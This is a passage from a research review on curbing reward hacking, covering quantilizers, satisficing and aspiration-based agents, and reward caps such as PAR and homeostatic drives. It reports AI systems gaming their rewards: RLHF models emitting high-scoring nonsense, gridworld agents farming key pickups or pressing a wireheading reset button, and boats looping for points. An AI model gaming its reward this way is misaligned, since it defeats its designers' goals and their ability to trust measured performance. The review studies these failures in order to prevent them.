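- In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. Quantilizers with larger q did not improve on it much.
- In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

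The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong, because imitation was one of the baselines. The paper charts five training runs per setting but gives no numerical scores, so we can't calculate what share of the available gain each method kept.

The paper is also inconsistent about which quantilizers Carey tested. The methods section gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear success, at q = 0.01, is outside that range.

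### How much of the credit belongs to imitation?

Unlike a maximizer, a quantilizer trained this way copies people, and it copies only their highest-scoring episodes. The imitator copies people without selecting episodes by score, so comparing it with the maximizer isolates the effect of imitation, and comparing it with the quantilizer isolates the effect of selection.

In all three games, the protection against reward hacking came from imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the imitator did slightly better than the quantilizers, which beat the maximizer. In Hopper, the imitator also beat the maximizer and did about as well as a quantilizer with a large q, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better.

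Selecting episodes by proxy reward can only help if those with a high proxy reward also tend to have a high true reward. This was true of human play in Hopper, which is why Carey expected the improvement. But selection changes more than the average quality of the episodes, and Carey's experiments don't separate the effects of these changes.

One of these is the amount of training data. At q = 0.01, the network learns from about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on only four games of pinball may play badly even if those games were very good. The shortage of data could explain some of the poor results, and it makes the success in Hopper more impressive.

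The Hopper result may also be partly due to consistency, which would make it less impressive. Two people recorded the episodes, perhaps with different styles. Carey's network predicted how each joint would move and used the average of its predictions, so training on both players could have produced a blend that neither would have used. If the best 38 episodes had a more uniform style, they would have been easier to copy, regardless of their quality. The paper doesn't report results for a network trained on 38 random episodes, which would measure the effect of less data, or on 38 random episodes from a single player, which would help measure the effect of consistency.

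In theory, Video Pinball was the best case for quantilizing, because it was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The results suggest, however, that the networks there poorly imitated the top episodes they were meant to copy. Carey selected those episodes by proxy reward, so their average proxy reward rises as q shrinks, and an accurate imitator's would rise too. The trained quantilizers' proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper but had no clear trend in Video Pinball. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, so the Video Pinball runs barely test it.

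An exact quantilizer might have lost to imitation as well, if the top episodes didn't score enough to make up for their hidden costs.

The quantilizer succeeded in Hopper, but no guarantee applied there, since the proxy could be wrong by any amount in either direction. The cap on each behavior was also very loose at q = 0.01, so something that people did in one episode out of 100 could become the quantilizer's only behavior. At settings with a tighter cap, the quantilizer did little better than plain imitation.

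### Quantilizers since 2019

There are few later experiments. Carey mentions that other researchers had independently arrived at quantilizing in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model, using the model's predicted performance as the proxy. They did not analyze in much detail why it worked. The most similar recent method is the softened best-of-n selection in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, which raised a robot controller's rate of safe task completion from 43.8% by 8 to 9 percentage points. It weights candidates by their scores, whereas a quantilizer samples from the top fraction in proportion to the candidates' original probabilities.

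No one seems to have published an experiment with a quantilizer built on a language model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling from a trusted model until an answer scores in the top fraction q on a reward model. With q = 0.01, this takes 100 draws per answer on average.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that the result would not be worth this cost. He writes that a quantilizer can be more powerful than the underlying model only by also being more dangerous. The 1/q cap supports part of this, because a smaller q allows both larger improvements and larger harms. But if the base model's serious errors are rare enough, a moderate q can still raise the expected true reward, as it did in the hospital example. Whether this happens with real models and real reward models has to be tested, and one success in three small games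 is not enough to settle it.

A language model would be a better test than Carey's games in at least one way. Experimenters can draw as many samples from it as their compute allows, so they don't have to rely on a fixed set of demonstrations or train a second network to imitate the best ones. They may also be able to reuse data from studies of best-of-n, which score many answers to each prompt with both a proxy and a gold reward model. If there are 1,000 answers to each prompt, the average gold score of the 100 with the highest proxy scores is the true reward of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Repeating the calculation for other values of q would give the quantilizer's whole Goodhart curve.

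The same data would allow a fair comparison with best-of-n. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and best-of-26 are both about 2.3 nats from the base model, but best-of-26 can make a bad answer up to 26 times as likely as before, and the quantilizer at most 10 times. The quantilizer's average answer has slightly lower proxy reward, ranking at the 95th percentile of the base model's answers, compared with the 96th for best-of-26. Using the quantilizer instead could prevent a good deal of harm if the worst errors are concentrated among the very highest proxy scores, but it would prevent almost none if they are spread evenly across the top tenth.

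Developers often train language models on their own highest-scoring answers, which resembles Carey's procedure. But they usually repeat it, starting each round from the previous round's model. Three rounds that each keep the top tenth can multiply the probability of an answer by 1,000, so a developer who wanted the protection of q = 0.1 would have to stop after one round.

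## What happens when an agent aims for a target, not a maximum?

A satisficer limits how much reward the agent tries to get, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more often the agent does something than the base policy does. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1956 as a realistic model of how people and animals choose. Comparing every option takes time and energy, so an animal searches only until it finds one that is good enough. An option is good enough if it reaches an aspiration level, often written ℵ (the Hebrew letter aleph). *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024) gives the example of driving to work, where any route that is safe and gets you there on time will do.

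Simon's argument is about the effort of searching, and it holds even if the reward is correct. The claim that satisficing prevents Goodharting needs its own argument and evidence. Most experiments on satisficing agents don't provide that evidence, because they used a correct reward.

Researchers have built three kinds of agent from Simon's idea:

- A threshold agent accepts any policy whose expected return is at least ℵ.
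- An exact-target agent aims for an expected return equal to ℵ.
- An interval agent keeps its expected return between a lower and an upper limit.

If the target is 20 apples, a threshold agent may collect 20 or 20,000. An exact-target agent collects 20 on average, and an interval agent might average anywhere from 18 to 22.

### Can a satisficer still choose an extreme action?

A threshold excludes only low-scoring options, so it leaves in the very high-scoring ones, which are usually the source of danger. Suppose the program in the hospital from the quantilizer example must remove at least 300 names from the waiting list. Four actions qualify: deleting old entries (900 names), paying a private clinic (400), operating on weekends (350) and operating in the evenings (300). Deletion has a true reward of −2,000, and the proxy matches the true reward for every other action.

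| How the program chooses | Chance of deletion | Expected names removed | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no target | 1% | 175 | 146 |
| Threshold: highest-scoring action that qualifies | 100% | 900 | −2,000 |
| Threshold: any qualifying action, with equal odds | 25% | 488 | −238 |
| Threshold: draws from the base policy until one qualifies | 5% | 363 | 218 |
| Exact target: operates in the evenings | 0% | 300 | 300 |
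| Exact target: deletes a third of the time, otherwise does nothing | 33% | 300 | −667 |

Every program with a target meets it, but their true rewards range from −2,000 to 300. So the objection that a satisficer may still choose an extreme action is correct. Several policies meet the target, and any protection against extreme actions comes from the rule for choosing among them.

The program that draws from the base policy comes closest to Simon's description, and it is also exactly a quantilizer. The four qualifying actions have a combined base probability of 0.20, so q is 0.2 and deletion becomes five times as likely as under the base policy. The agent that Everitt and colleagues tested on a grid with a corrupt tile was also a threshold agent, with δ as its aspiration level. Their experiment is one of the few tests of satisficing with a reward that was actually wrong.

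The level of the target matters as well. Only deletion removes more than 400 names, so any target above 400 forces the program to delete entries at least some of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example, meant to show how a maximizer finds a rare hack, that makes the same point about satisficers. A language model can give three answers to a prompt:

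| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always gives the hack. Suppose a threshold agent instead samples from the base model until an answer has a proxy reward of at least 0.60. It gives the good answer 96% of the time and raises the average true reward from the base model's 0.74 to 0.88, which is 88% of the available gain. At a threshold of 0.63, only the hack qualifies, so the agent gives it every time. The designers would have to set the threshold below the narrow range where only the hack qualifies, without seeing the true rewards.

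A target can come from people's own standards. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing* trains an agent to exceed the level that human demonstrators would find acceptable, such as a novice's slow, jerky landing in a lunar lander game. But its agents learn from demonstrations and try to surpass the standard, so the experiments don't test whether stopping at a target protects against a flawed reward.

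### Learning to hit a target

In 2023, Clément Dumas, working with Jobst Heitzig, tried to build an exact-target agent by modifying Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning favors the action with the highest estimated value, written Q(s, a). Dumas's agents aim for a point between the lowest and the highest, and the local relative aspiration λ gives its position:

$$\lambda = \frac{\aleph - \min_a Q(s,a)}{\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)}.$$

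At λ = 1 the agent maximizes, and at λ = 0 it minimizes. Suppose three actions have values of 2, 5 and 10, and the target is 8. The target is 6 above the lowest value, and the full range is 8, so λ is 6/8 = 0.75. No action is worth 8, so the agent mixes the nearest action on each side, taking the one worth 10 with probability 0.6 and the one worth 5 with probability 0.4. Using the nearest actions keeps the agent from randomizing between the best and worst actions when one with an intermediate value is available.

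The simplest version keeps λ fixed. Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Dumas replaced the maximum with min Q + λ(max Q − min Q). The estimates converge for any λ, but designers can't reliably predict the return from λ. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks from a set of slot-machine arms and no choice affects the next, the return rises linearly with λ. When actions affect later states, the relationship may not be linear. In one small example the return is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5 out of a possible 20, not 10.

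Designers who want a particular return therefore have to set a target for the whole episode and let the agent update it. The obvious method is to subtract each reward from the target. Ignoring discounting, an agent with a target of 10 that has received 4 now aims for 6. When rewards are random, this method can miss the target on average. Suppose the first action brings 15 half the time and 1 the other half. After a 1, the agent can collect the remaining 9 and finish with 10. After a 15, it would have to lose 5, and if it can't, it finishes with 15. Its average return is then 12.5.

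Aspiration rescaling solves this by carrying forward a relative position. For the action it has chosen, the agent estimates Q under its own policy, an upper value Q̄ that assumes the best possible next action, and a lower value Q̲ that assumes the worst. It then computes

$$\lambda' = \frac{Q - \underline{Q}}{\overline{Q} - \underline{Q}}$$

and places its next target at that relative position between the lowest and highest values in whichever state it reaches. The new target is always achievable, and with exact estimates the agent gets the return it was set on average.

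Dumas tested the method with deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate Q) on a repeated bandit, a boat-racing grid and an empty grid with an exit. In the bandit, the network at first overshot every target. It chose the arms with the highest reward at the start of each episode, and later learned to avoid reward toward the end, which brought its average down to the target. Across the settings Dumas tried, the agent got closest to its targets when it relied mostly on plain subtraction, even though rescaling is better in theory.

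The deep version missed its target because rescaling needs three accurate values, and errors in each one affect the others through the policy. Ordinary Q-learning works as long as the best action has the highest estimate, even if every estimate is far too low. Early in training, the deep version's estimates were too low, so the agent picked the highest-valued actions to reach its target. Subtraction tolerates errors better because an agent that overshoots can stop collecting reward.

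Dumas then trained the upper and lower estimates separately, using two agents with fixed values of λ. After 100,000 steps in the bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled on their policies, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. Rescaling still did poorly in the empty grid, perhaps because one agent had mostly learned about a corner and the other about the way to the exit, though Dumas did not test that explanation.

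The rewards in the bandit and the empty grid were correct. The boat race has a flawed reward, because a boat can score by moving back and forth over the same tile, but the published results only compare the agent's return with its target. They don't show whether the boats went around the track. These experiments measure how well an agent can hit a target, but they don't test for Goodharting. The bandit agent's early behavior also points to a risk, because an agent that maximizes for half an episode and then idles gets a moderate average reward but spends half its time exploiting any flaw in the reward.

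### Planning to hit a target

Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, then set learning aside and assumed that the agent already has an accurate model of its environment. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the basic method. The agent tracks some quantity, such as a number of apples or a temperature, and more of it need not be better. Working backward from the end of the task, it computes the highest total it could expect from each state and action:

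$$\overline{V}(s) = \max_a \overline{Q}(s,a), \qquad \overline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta + \overline{V}(s')\big].$$

Here δ is the change in the quantity at this step. These are the Bellman equations of ordinary planning, and replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest expected total. Together they give each state and each action an interval of achievable totals. At every step the agent then does the following:

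1. It gives each action a target, which is the current target or, if that lies outside the action's interval, the nearest end of the interval.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between the two with odds that make their targets average to the current one.
4. In the new state, it sets a target at the same relative position in the state's interval as the action's target had in the action's interval.

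The post illustrates this with a robot that shops for apples. If it walks, it always reaches the market in time and can buy three apples or six. If it takes the bus, it gets there in time on only two thirds of trips. So walking can yield an average of 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4, and staying home 0. If the target is an average of 2.5 apples, the robot can walk with probability 5/6 and buy three, and otherwise stay home. It can also take the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, its target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The overall average is then two thirds of 3.75, which is 2.5.

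If the model is correct and the starting target is achievable, the expected total equals the target exactly. But an agent could meet any achievable target in expectation by maximizing for the whole episode with some probability and otherwise minimizing. An agent asked to restore the climate to its pre-industrial temperature might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm tries to avoid such lotteries by keeping each action's target as close as possible to the current one. However, an action whose interval excludes the current target still commits the agent to maximizing or minimizing from then on.

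According to the project, the main advantage of a target is that many policies can hit it, whereas usually only one or a few maximize a quantity. Designers can therefore use other criteria to choose a safe policy, and a target interval gives them even more policies to choose from. But good criteria are hard to find. In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule that favors keeping the target near the middle of what is achievable makes it pick six, six and two, then rest. A rule that favors small daily changes makes it wait four days, then pick two, six and six. Both rules were meant to prevent extreme actions, but the agent still picks the maximum of six apples on two days under either rule.

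Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the algorithm to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. An example is buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The target becomes a region, and the expected totals are certain to fall inside it if the model is right. The method needs a set of reference policies. In numerical tests on randomly generated environments, the number of attempts needed to find these policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. The tests measured computation, and included neither a flawed reward nor a true reward to compare with.

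Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. How safe this is depends on the share of adequate actions that are harmful, which is one in four in the hospital. They also suggest favoring actions close to a default policy learned from people, which would supply the trusted base policy that a random choice lacks.

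### Targets that save exploration

Another line of research uses targets for Simon's original purpose, to reduce the cost of searching. Michel studies bandits and counts only the shortfall below a satisfaction level S:

$$\text{satisficing regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - \mu_{A_t},\, 0\},$$

where μ is the average reward of the arm chosen at step t. With S = 0.8, each pull of an arm worth 0.75 costs 0.05, while arms worth 0.80 and 0.95 cost nothing.

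Standard algorithms keep retrying poor arms to check that they are poor, so their satisficing regret never stops growing. Michel proves that a satisficing algorithm can keep this regret below a fixed limit if some arm is worth more than S. In an experiment with 20 arms worth 0 to 0.95 and S = 0.8, Michel's algorithm soon settled on a satisfactory arm, while the standard UCB1 algorithm kept exploring.

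The rewards were noisy but correct. If one arm had a falsely high reading, satisficing might not help. The simplest of Michel's algorithms plays the arm with the highest observed average as soon as any arm reaches S, so it would tend to settle on the arm with the false reading.

Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, apply a similar idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their agent explores while its recent average return is below an overall target ℵ_G. Every state also has its own target, which lies somewhere between the value of the best action there and the overall target:

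$$\aleph(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big(\aleph_G - \max_a Q(s,a)\big).$$

The weight β is the fraction by which the recent return falls short of the overall target. Once the return reaches that target, β is zero, and each state's target becomes the value of its best action. The agent therefore favors the highest-valued action, as a maximizer would.

Its targets were also close to the maximum. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, the target was 195. In a navigation task with a single reward of 1, the target was 1. The method learned faster than standard deep Q-networks both with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In the navigation task, it reached an average return of 0.8 after about 100,000 episodes, compared with about 200,000 for the network with the bonus. The reward was correct in both tasks, so pursuing the maximum would have done no harm.

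### Targets for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models, whose designers usually want several things at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level on average. It works while the model is writing and needs no retraining. At each step it scores ten candidate tokens (pieces of words) by their estimated effect on the final rewards and favors those with higher scores. Harmlessness gets no weight when it is already well above its threshold.

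The motivation for using a target came from a small test. A reward model scored responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. Raising the score much above −12 would therefore gain little.

In the main experiment, SITAlign had a 22.3% lead in helpfulness over a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. The helpfulness score was how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the baseline's. SITAlign also met its threshold for harmlessness, though the other method scored higher on that. Raising the threshold made the answers less helpful, and the gain in harmlessness soon leveled off.

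These rewards came from learned reward models, which are always imperfect, and GPT-4 judged the results separately. But the experimenters did not optimize progressively harder to see whether the reward models would fail. SITAlign also still maximizes the helpfulness reward, limited only by a KL penalty. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) had already tested a method on rewards that did fail. It combined several reward models, each a useful guide only up to some score. The training method adjusts the weight on each reward model to keep its score from exceeding that point, which improved performance in a separate evaluation. This result is the most direct evidence here that a target can reduce Goodharting in a language model.

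Choosing the targets meant finding the point where each reward model stops being useful, which takes an independent measure of quality that designers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlations between the reward models strongly affect where these points lie, so designers can't safely test each model separately and then combine the results. An adaptive version of the method searches for the points during a single training run.

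Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that this method stays too close to the initial model and so misses better policies. Their data also show a limitation of any target based on a score. They separated responses made entirely of tokens supported by the reward model's training data from responses with at least one unsupported token. When comparing responses with the initial model's, the proxy agreed with a gold reward model 75.9% of the time for the supported group but only 58.1% for the unsupported group, where guessing would give 50%. The proxy's score is therefore much less reliable for responses with unsupported tokens, but a threshold treats equal scores the same in both groups.

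## Does capping the reward prevent its exploitation?

A target changes what the agent aims for, whereas a cap changes the reward and leaves the agent a maximizer. Since scores above the cap earn no extra reward, the agent should have no incentive to game the reward to reach them. But some exploits produce ordinary scores with less effort than the real task takes, and a cap does nothing to prevent those.

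Capping the reward prevented most of the damage when researchers trained language models on a flawed reward model. But in a small gridworld, agents that could get a capped reward by pressing a button almost never learned their task, even though finishing it would have earned them more.

### Three kinds of cap

The simplest cap is a ceiling, which replaces the proxy reward r with min(r, C). In the hospital example, a ceiling of 300 names gives the same reward to all four actions that reach it, including deleting old entries. The reward no longer favors deletion over the other three, but it doesn't discourage it either, so the outcome depends on how training breaks the tie. A KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of what the base policy usually does. If that penalty is very weak, the result is the 0.2-quantilizer, which deletes entries 5% of the time.

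A saturating transform levels off gradually. The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0. It keeps different scores distinct and in the same order, so a perfect maximizer of the transformed score alone would still choose the highest-scoring response. It can reduce exploitation because further gains at high scores add so little reward that other terms in the objective outweigh them.

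A homeostatic reward imitates hunger. The agent has internal needs and earns reward for relieving them. Some versions also penalize excess, so the agent loses reward for overeating as well as for starving. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals like these lower the stakes of optimization and weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Under a simple ceiling, an agent that has reached the maximum gets the same reward whether or not it eats more. A homeostatic penalty breaks this tie by reducing the reward for eating more, but only if the agent's sensors register the excess.

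### Capping a reward model's scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested reward caps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains on the scores of a reward model fitted to human preferences. They trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. To approximate the true reward, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the trained model's answers with the base policy's.

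Without a cap, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate against the base policy collapsed. When a user wanted slides on chip design in aerospace, the model strung technical and space-related words together into nonsense. In a later run, a user wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and the model praised the Caribbean at length without comparing any prices.

Capping the reward, for example with min(r, 5), reduced the damage from exploitation, and lower caps reduced it more. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. It lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate.

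The method that Fu and colleagues recommend, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{capped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here r_ref is the proxy reward of a base-policy response to the same prompt. The sigmoid of r − r_ref is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the base one. Training starts from the base policy, so r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. A sigmoid of r alone did much worse.

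The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores are for two-turn conversations and range from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against base policy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Uncapped | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 1.3 |
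| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The clipped reward also had a ceiling, one standard deviation above the running average of the scores. This ceiling rises with the scores, so the policy can always gain a little more, which probably explains why the clipped reward failed so badly. The log-sigmoid comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which recommends it for concentrating training on poor outputs. The log-sigmoid's ceiling is fixed, but the win rate still declined during training and ended roughly level with the base policy's.

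The rescaled reward did nearly as well as PAR even though it never levels off. It divides the reward by the range of scores seen so far. Dividing a reward by ten leads to the same best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient by ten, so some of the benefit in this table may come from making the reward small relative to the KL penalty. The comparison used a coefficient of 0.005, at which one extra point of uncapped reward offsets the penalty for 200 more nats of KL divergence. Under PAR, going from 5 to 6 points above the base response offsets the penalty for less than one nat.

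The shape of the cap mattered more when training lasted longer. In a second pass through the data, the win rate with the rescaled reward fell, while the win rate with PAR stayed comparatively high and stable.

### A ceiling in the wrong place

Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that rises later, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is how far a response's score exceeds the base response's score. Like PAR, it is capped at 1.

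| Score above the base response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Late-rising sigmoid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The late-rising version had low win rates early on, since small improvements earned almost nothing, and it ended in reward hacking.

Another of their measurements suggests why. The reward model's preference for a response, expressed as a probability, tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 but predicted them poorly beyond that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the base response. At that score, PAR has given 60% of the reward available above its starting point, but the late-rising sigmoid has given less than 1%, so nearly all of its reward is for improvements that the reward model measures badly.

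PAR also prevented collapse in two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, which both collapsed under uncapped PPO. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse even without a cap, and PAR made little difference to it. These tests used a second data set and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from the Gemma2-2B run and gave the PAR-trained model win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

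Capping the reward with PAR did not stop Goodharting under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the uncapped reward, and it also fell with PAR, ending near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the uncapped reward finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

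Fu and colleagues think PAR works largely by steadying the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. They prove that a capped reward limits the variance of the critic's training target, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. GRPO has no critic to steady, and it divides the differences among the answers' rewards by their standard deviation, which may enlarge differences that the cap had shrunk.

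PAR hardly raised the peak win rate. It mainly reduced the drop that followed, keeping the win rate near its peak for longer.

### A reward that cannot exceed 0.75

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a homeostatic reward with a provable limit. The agents trained in two small gridworlds from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must use a key to unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A quick solution earns a task reward of nearly 1, a slow one earns as little as 0.1, and failure earns nothing.

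Metoyer added a second reward to help the agents learn. Each agent had three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open), which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. Every need grew by a fixed amount per step. Seeing a new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object reduced the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing a door did the same for the need to open. The agent's total drive D, and its reward at each step, were

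$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Adding up these rewards over an episode of T steps cancels every term except the first and the last:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

The drive is never negative, and it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no episode can earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs. Discounting with a factor γ below 1 doesn't change this limit. Each drive value after the first is subtracted from the total and added back one step later with a smaller weight, so it can't raise the total.

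An agent can't get around the limit in the long run by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up relieves the need to grasp, but the agent loses exactly as much reward while the need grows as it gains by relieving it later.

Some agents in DoorKey still learned this kind of farming. None of 20 training runs ended in it when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At 1/20, the farmers' needs reduced their reward by between 1.3 and 1.5 per episode, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum while they handled the key.

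Farming depended on advantage normalization, a common training option that rescales the learning signal in each batch to a standard size. With normalization off, none of 100 runs farmed the capped reward. Metoyer also tested a fixed, uncapped bonus for each rewarded event. With normalization off, all 20 of those runs farmed the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per episode, so the cap prevented farming in this comparison. KeyCorridor agents with the capped reward did pick up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all of them stopped.

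### An action that resets the needs

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero, a simple form of wireheading (tampering with one's own reward signal). Taking this action at the start of an episode gives the agent the full 0.75 at once. The limit still holds because the sum telescopes as before.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
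|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, PPO solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 without it. With the reset, PPO did worse with the extra reward than with the task reward alone, which solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalization on.

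The agents were not following the best policy for their reward. An episode that doesn't solve the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 DoorKey layouts and calculated the return from resetting the needs once or twice along the way. The lowest discounted return was 1.46, nearly double the most a failed episode can earn. On a simplified grid, the exact best policy reset its needs once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained agents earned only 0.69 to 0.72. The objective was sound but the agents failed to optimize it, so a better learner should do better here. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks found the exploit.

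Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments and assumed an agent that sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area in front of them.

The behavior PPO learned was less purposeful than the term "wireheading" suggests. When needs grew slowly, the DoorKey agents used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their overall behavior was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six and usually ran out of time.

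Metoyer's untested explanation is that a random agent resets its needs about 91 times per full episode, so it collects almost the entire 0.75 without learning anything. After that, the agent mostly learns from its needs when to press the button, and those frequent small rewards may keep it from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal by chance at some point. Of the 77 that later failed, only seven had partly learned the task and then declined, so the problem was mostly a failure to learn, not Goodharting.

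### Charging for the reset

Metoyer fixed the problem in DoorKey, with slow growth and normalization on, by subtracting a small penalty for each reset. With a penalty of 0.1, PPO solved the task in all 20 runs, though it learned more slowly than agents that had no reset action. It also solved all 20 with a penalty of 1, but only 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01.

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. PPO still used the reset 27 times per episode at a penalty of 0.01, so a penalty almost large enough to deter an optimal agent may have little effect on a trained one. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

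Penalizing tampering requires designers to recognize it and detect every instance. Designers who can do that might remove the action instead. The result is more useful when the action has legitimate uses or is impractical to remove.

The size of this effect surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with the cost set to 0.1. Metoyer registered predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. Metoyer also wrongly predicted that farming would spread to KeyCorridor. Metoyer thought the cause of farming was that agents fell into it before they had found the goal, but 10 of 20 still farmed when they started in the goal room early in training, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, but the recorded times are self-reported.

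All these results come from one algorithm in two simple tasks. The failed policies are nearly random, and an obvious possible cause is the entropy coefficient, the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly. Metoyer never varied it, but doing so would take little compute, since the preregistered experiments took about 13 hours on a single desktop-class computer.

### Can agents recognize too much of a good thing?

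In Metoyer's work, exceeding a need carried no penalty. Pihlakas tested agents on needs that did carry one, in a gridworld with a 5 × 5 area to move in. When more food was always better, deep Q-networks averaged 19.9, as good as a set of handwritten rules. When eating too little or too much was penalized, the handwritten rules still averaged 8.2, which shows that the task was feasible. But three standard learning algorithms, including PPO, averaged between −90.7 and −92.4, about the same as an agent that acted at random (−90.8). Even when the layout never changed, the best of them reached only −72.9.

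GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, scored −92.75 in its single trial, and exactly twice that, −185.50, when it had to drink as well as eat. Two agents trained on fixed layouts by a quite different algorithm got the same two scores. The most likely explanation is that none of them ever ate or drank. If so, the penalty for excess never applied, and these trials show only that the agents couldn't learn the task.

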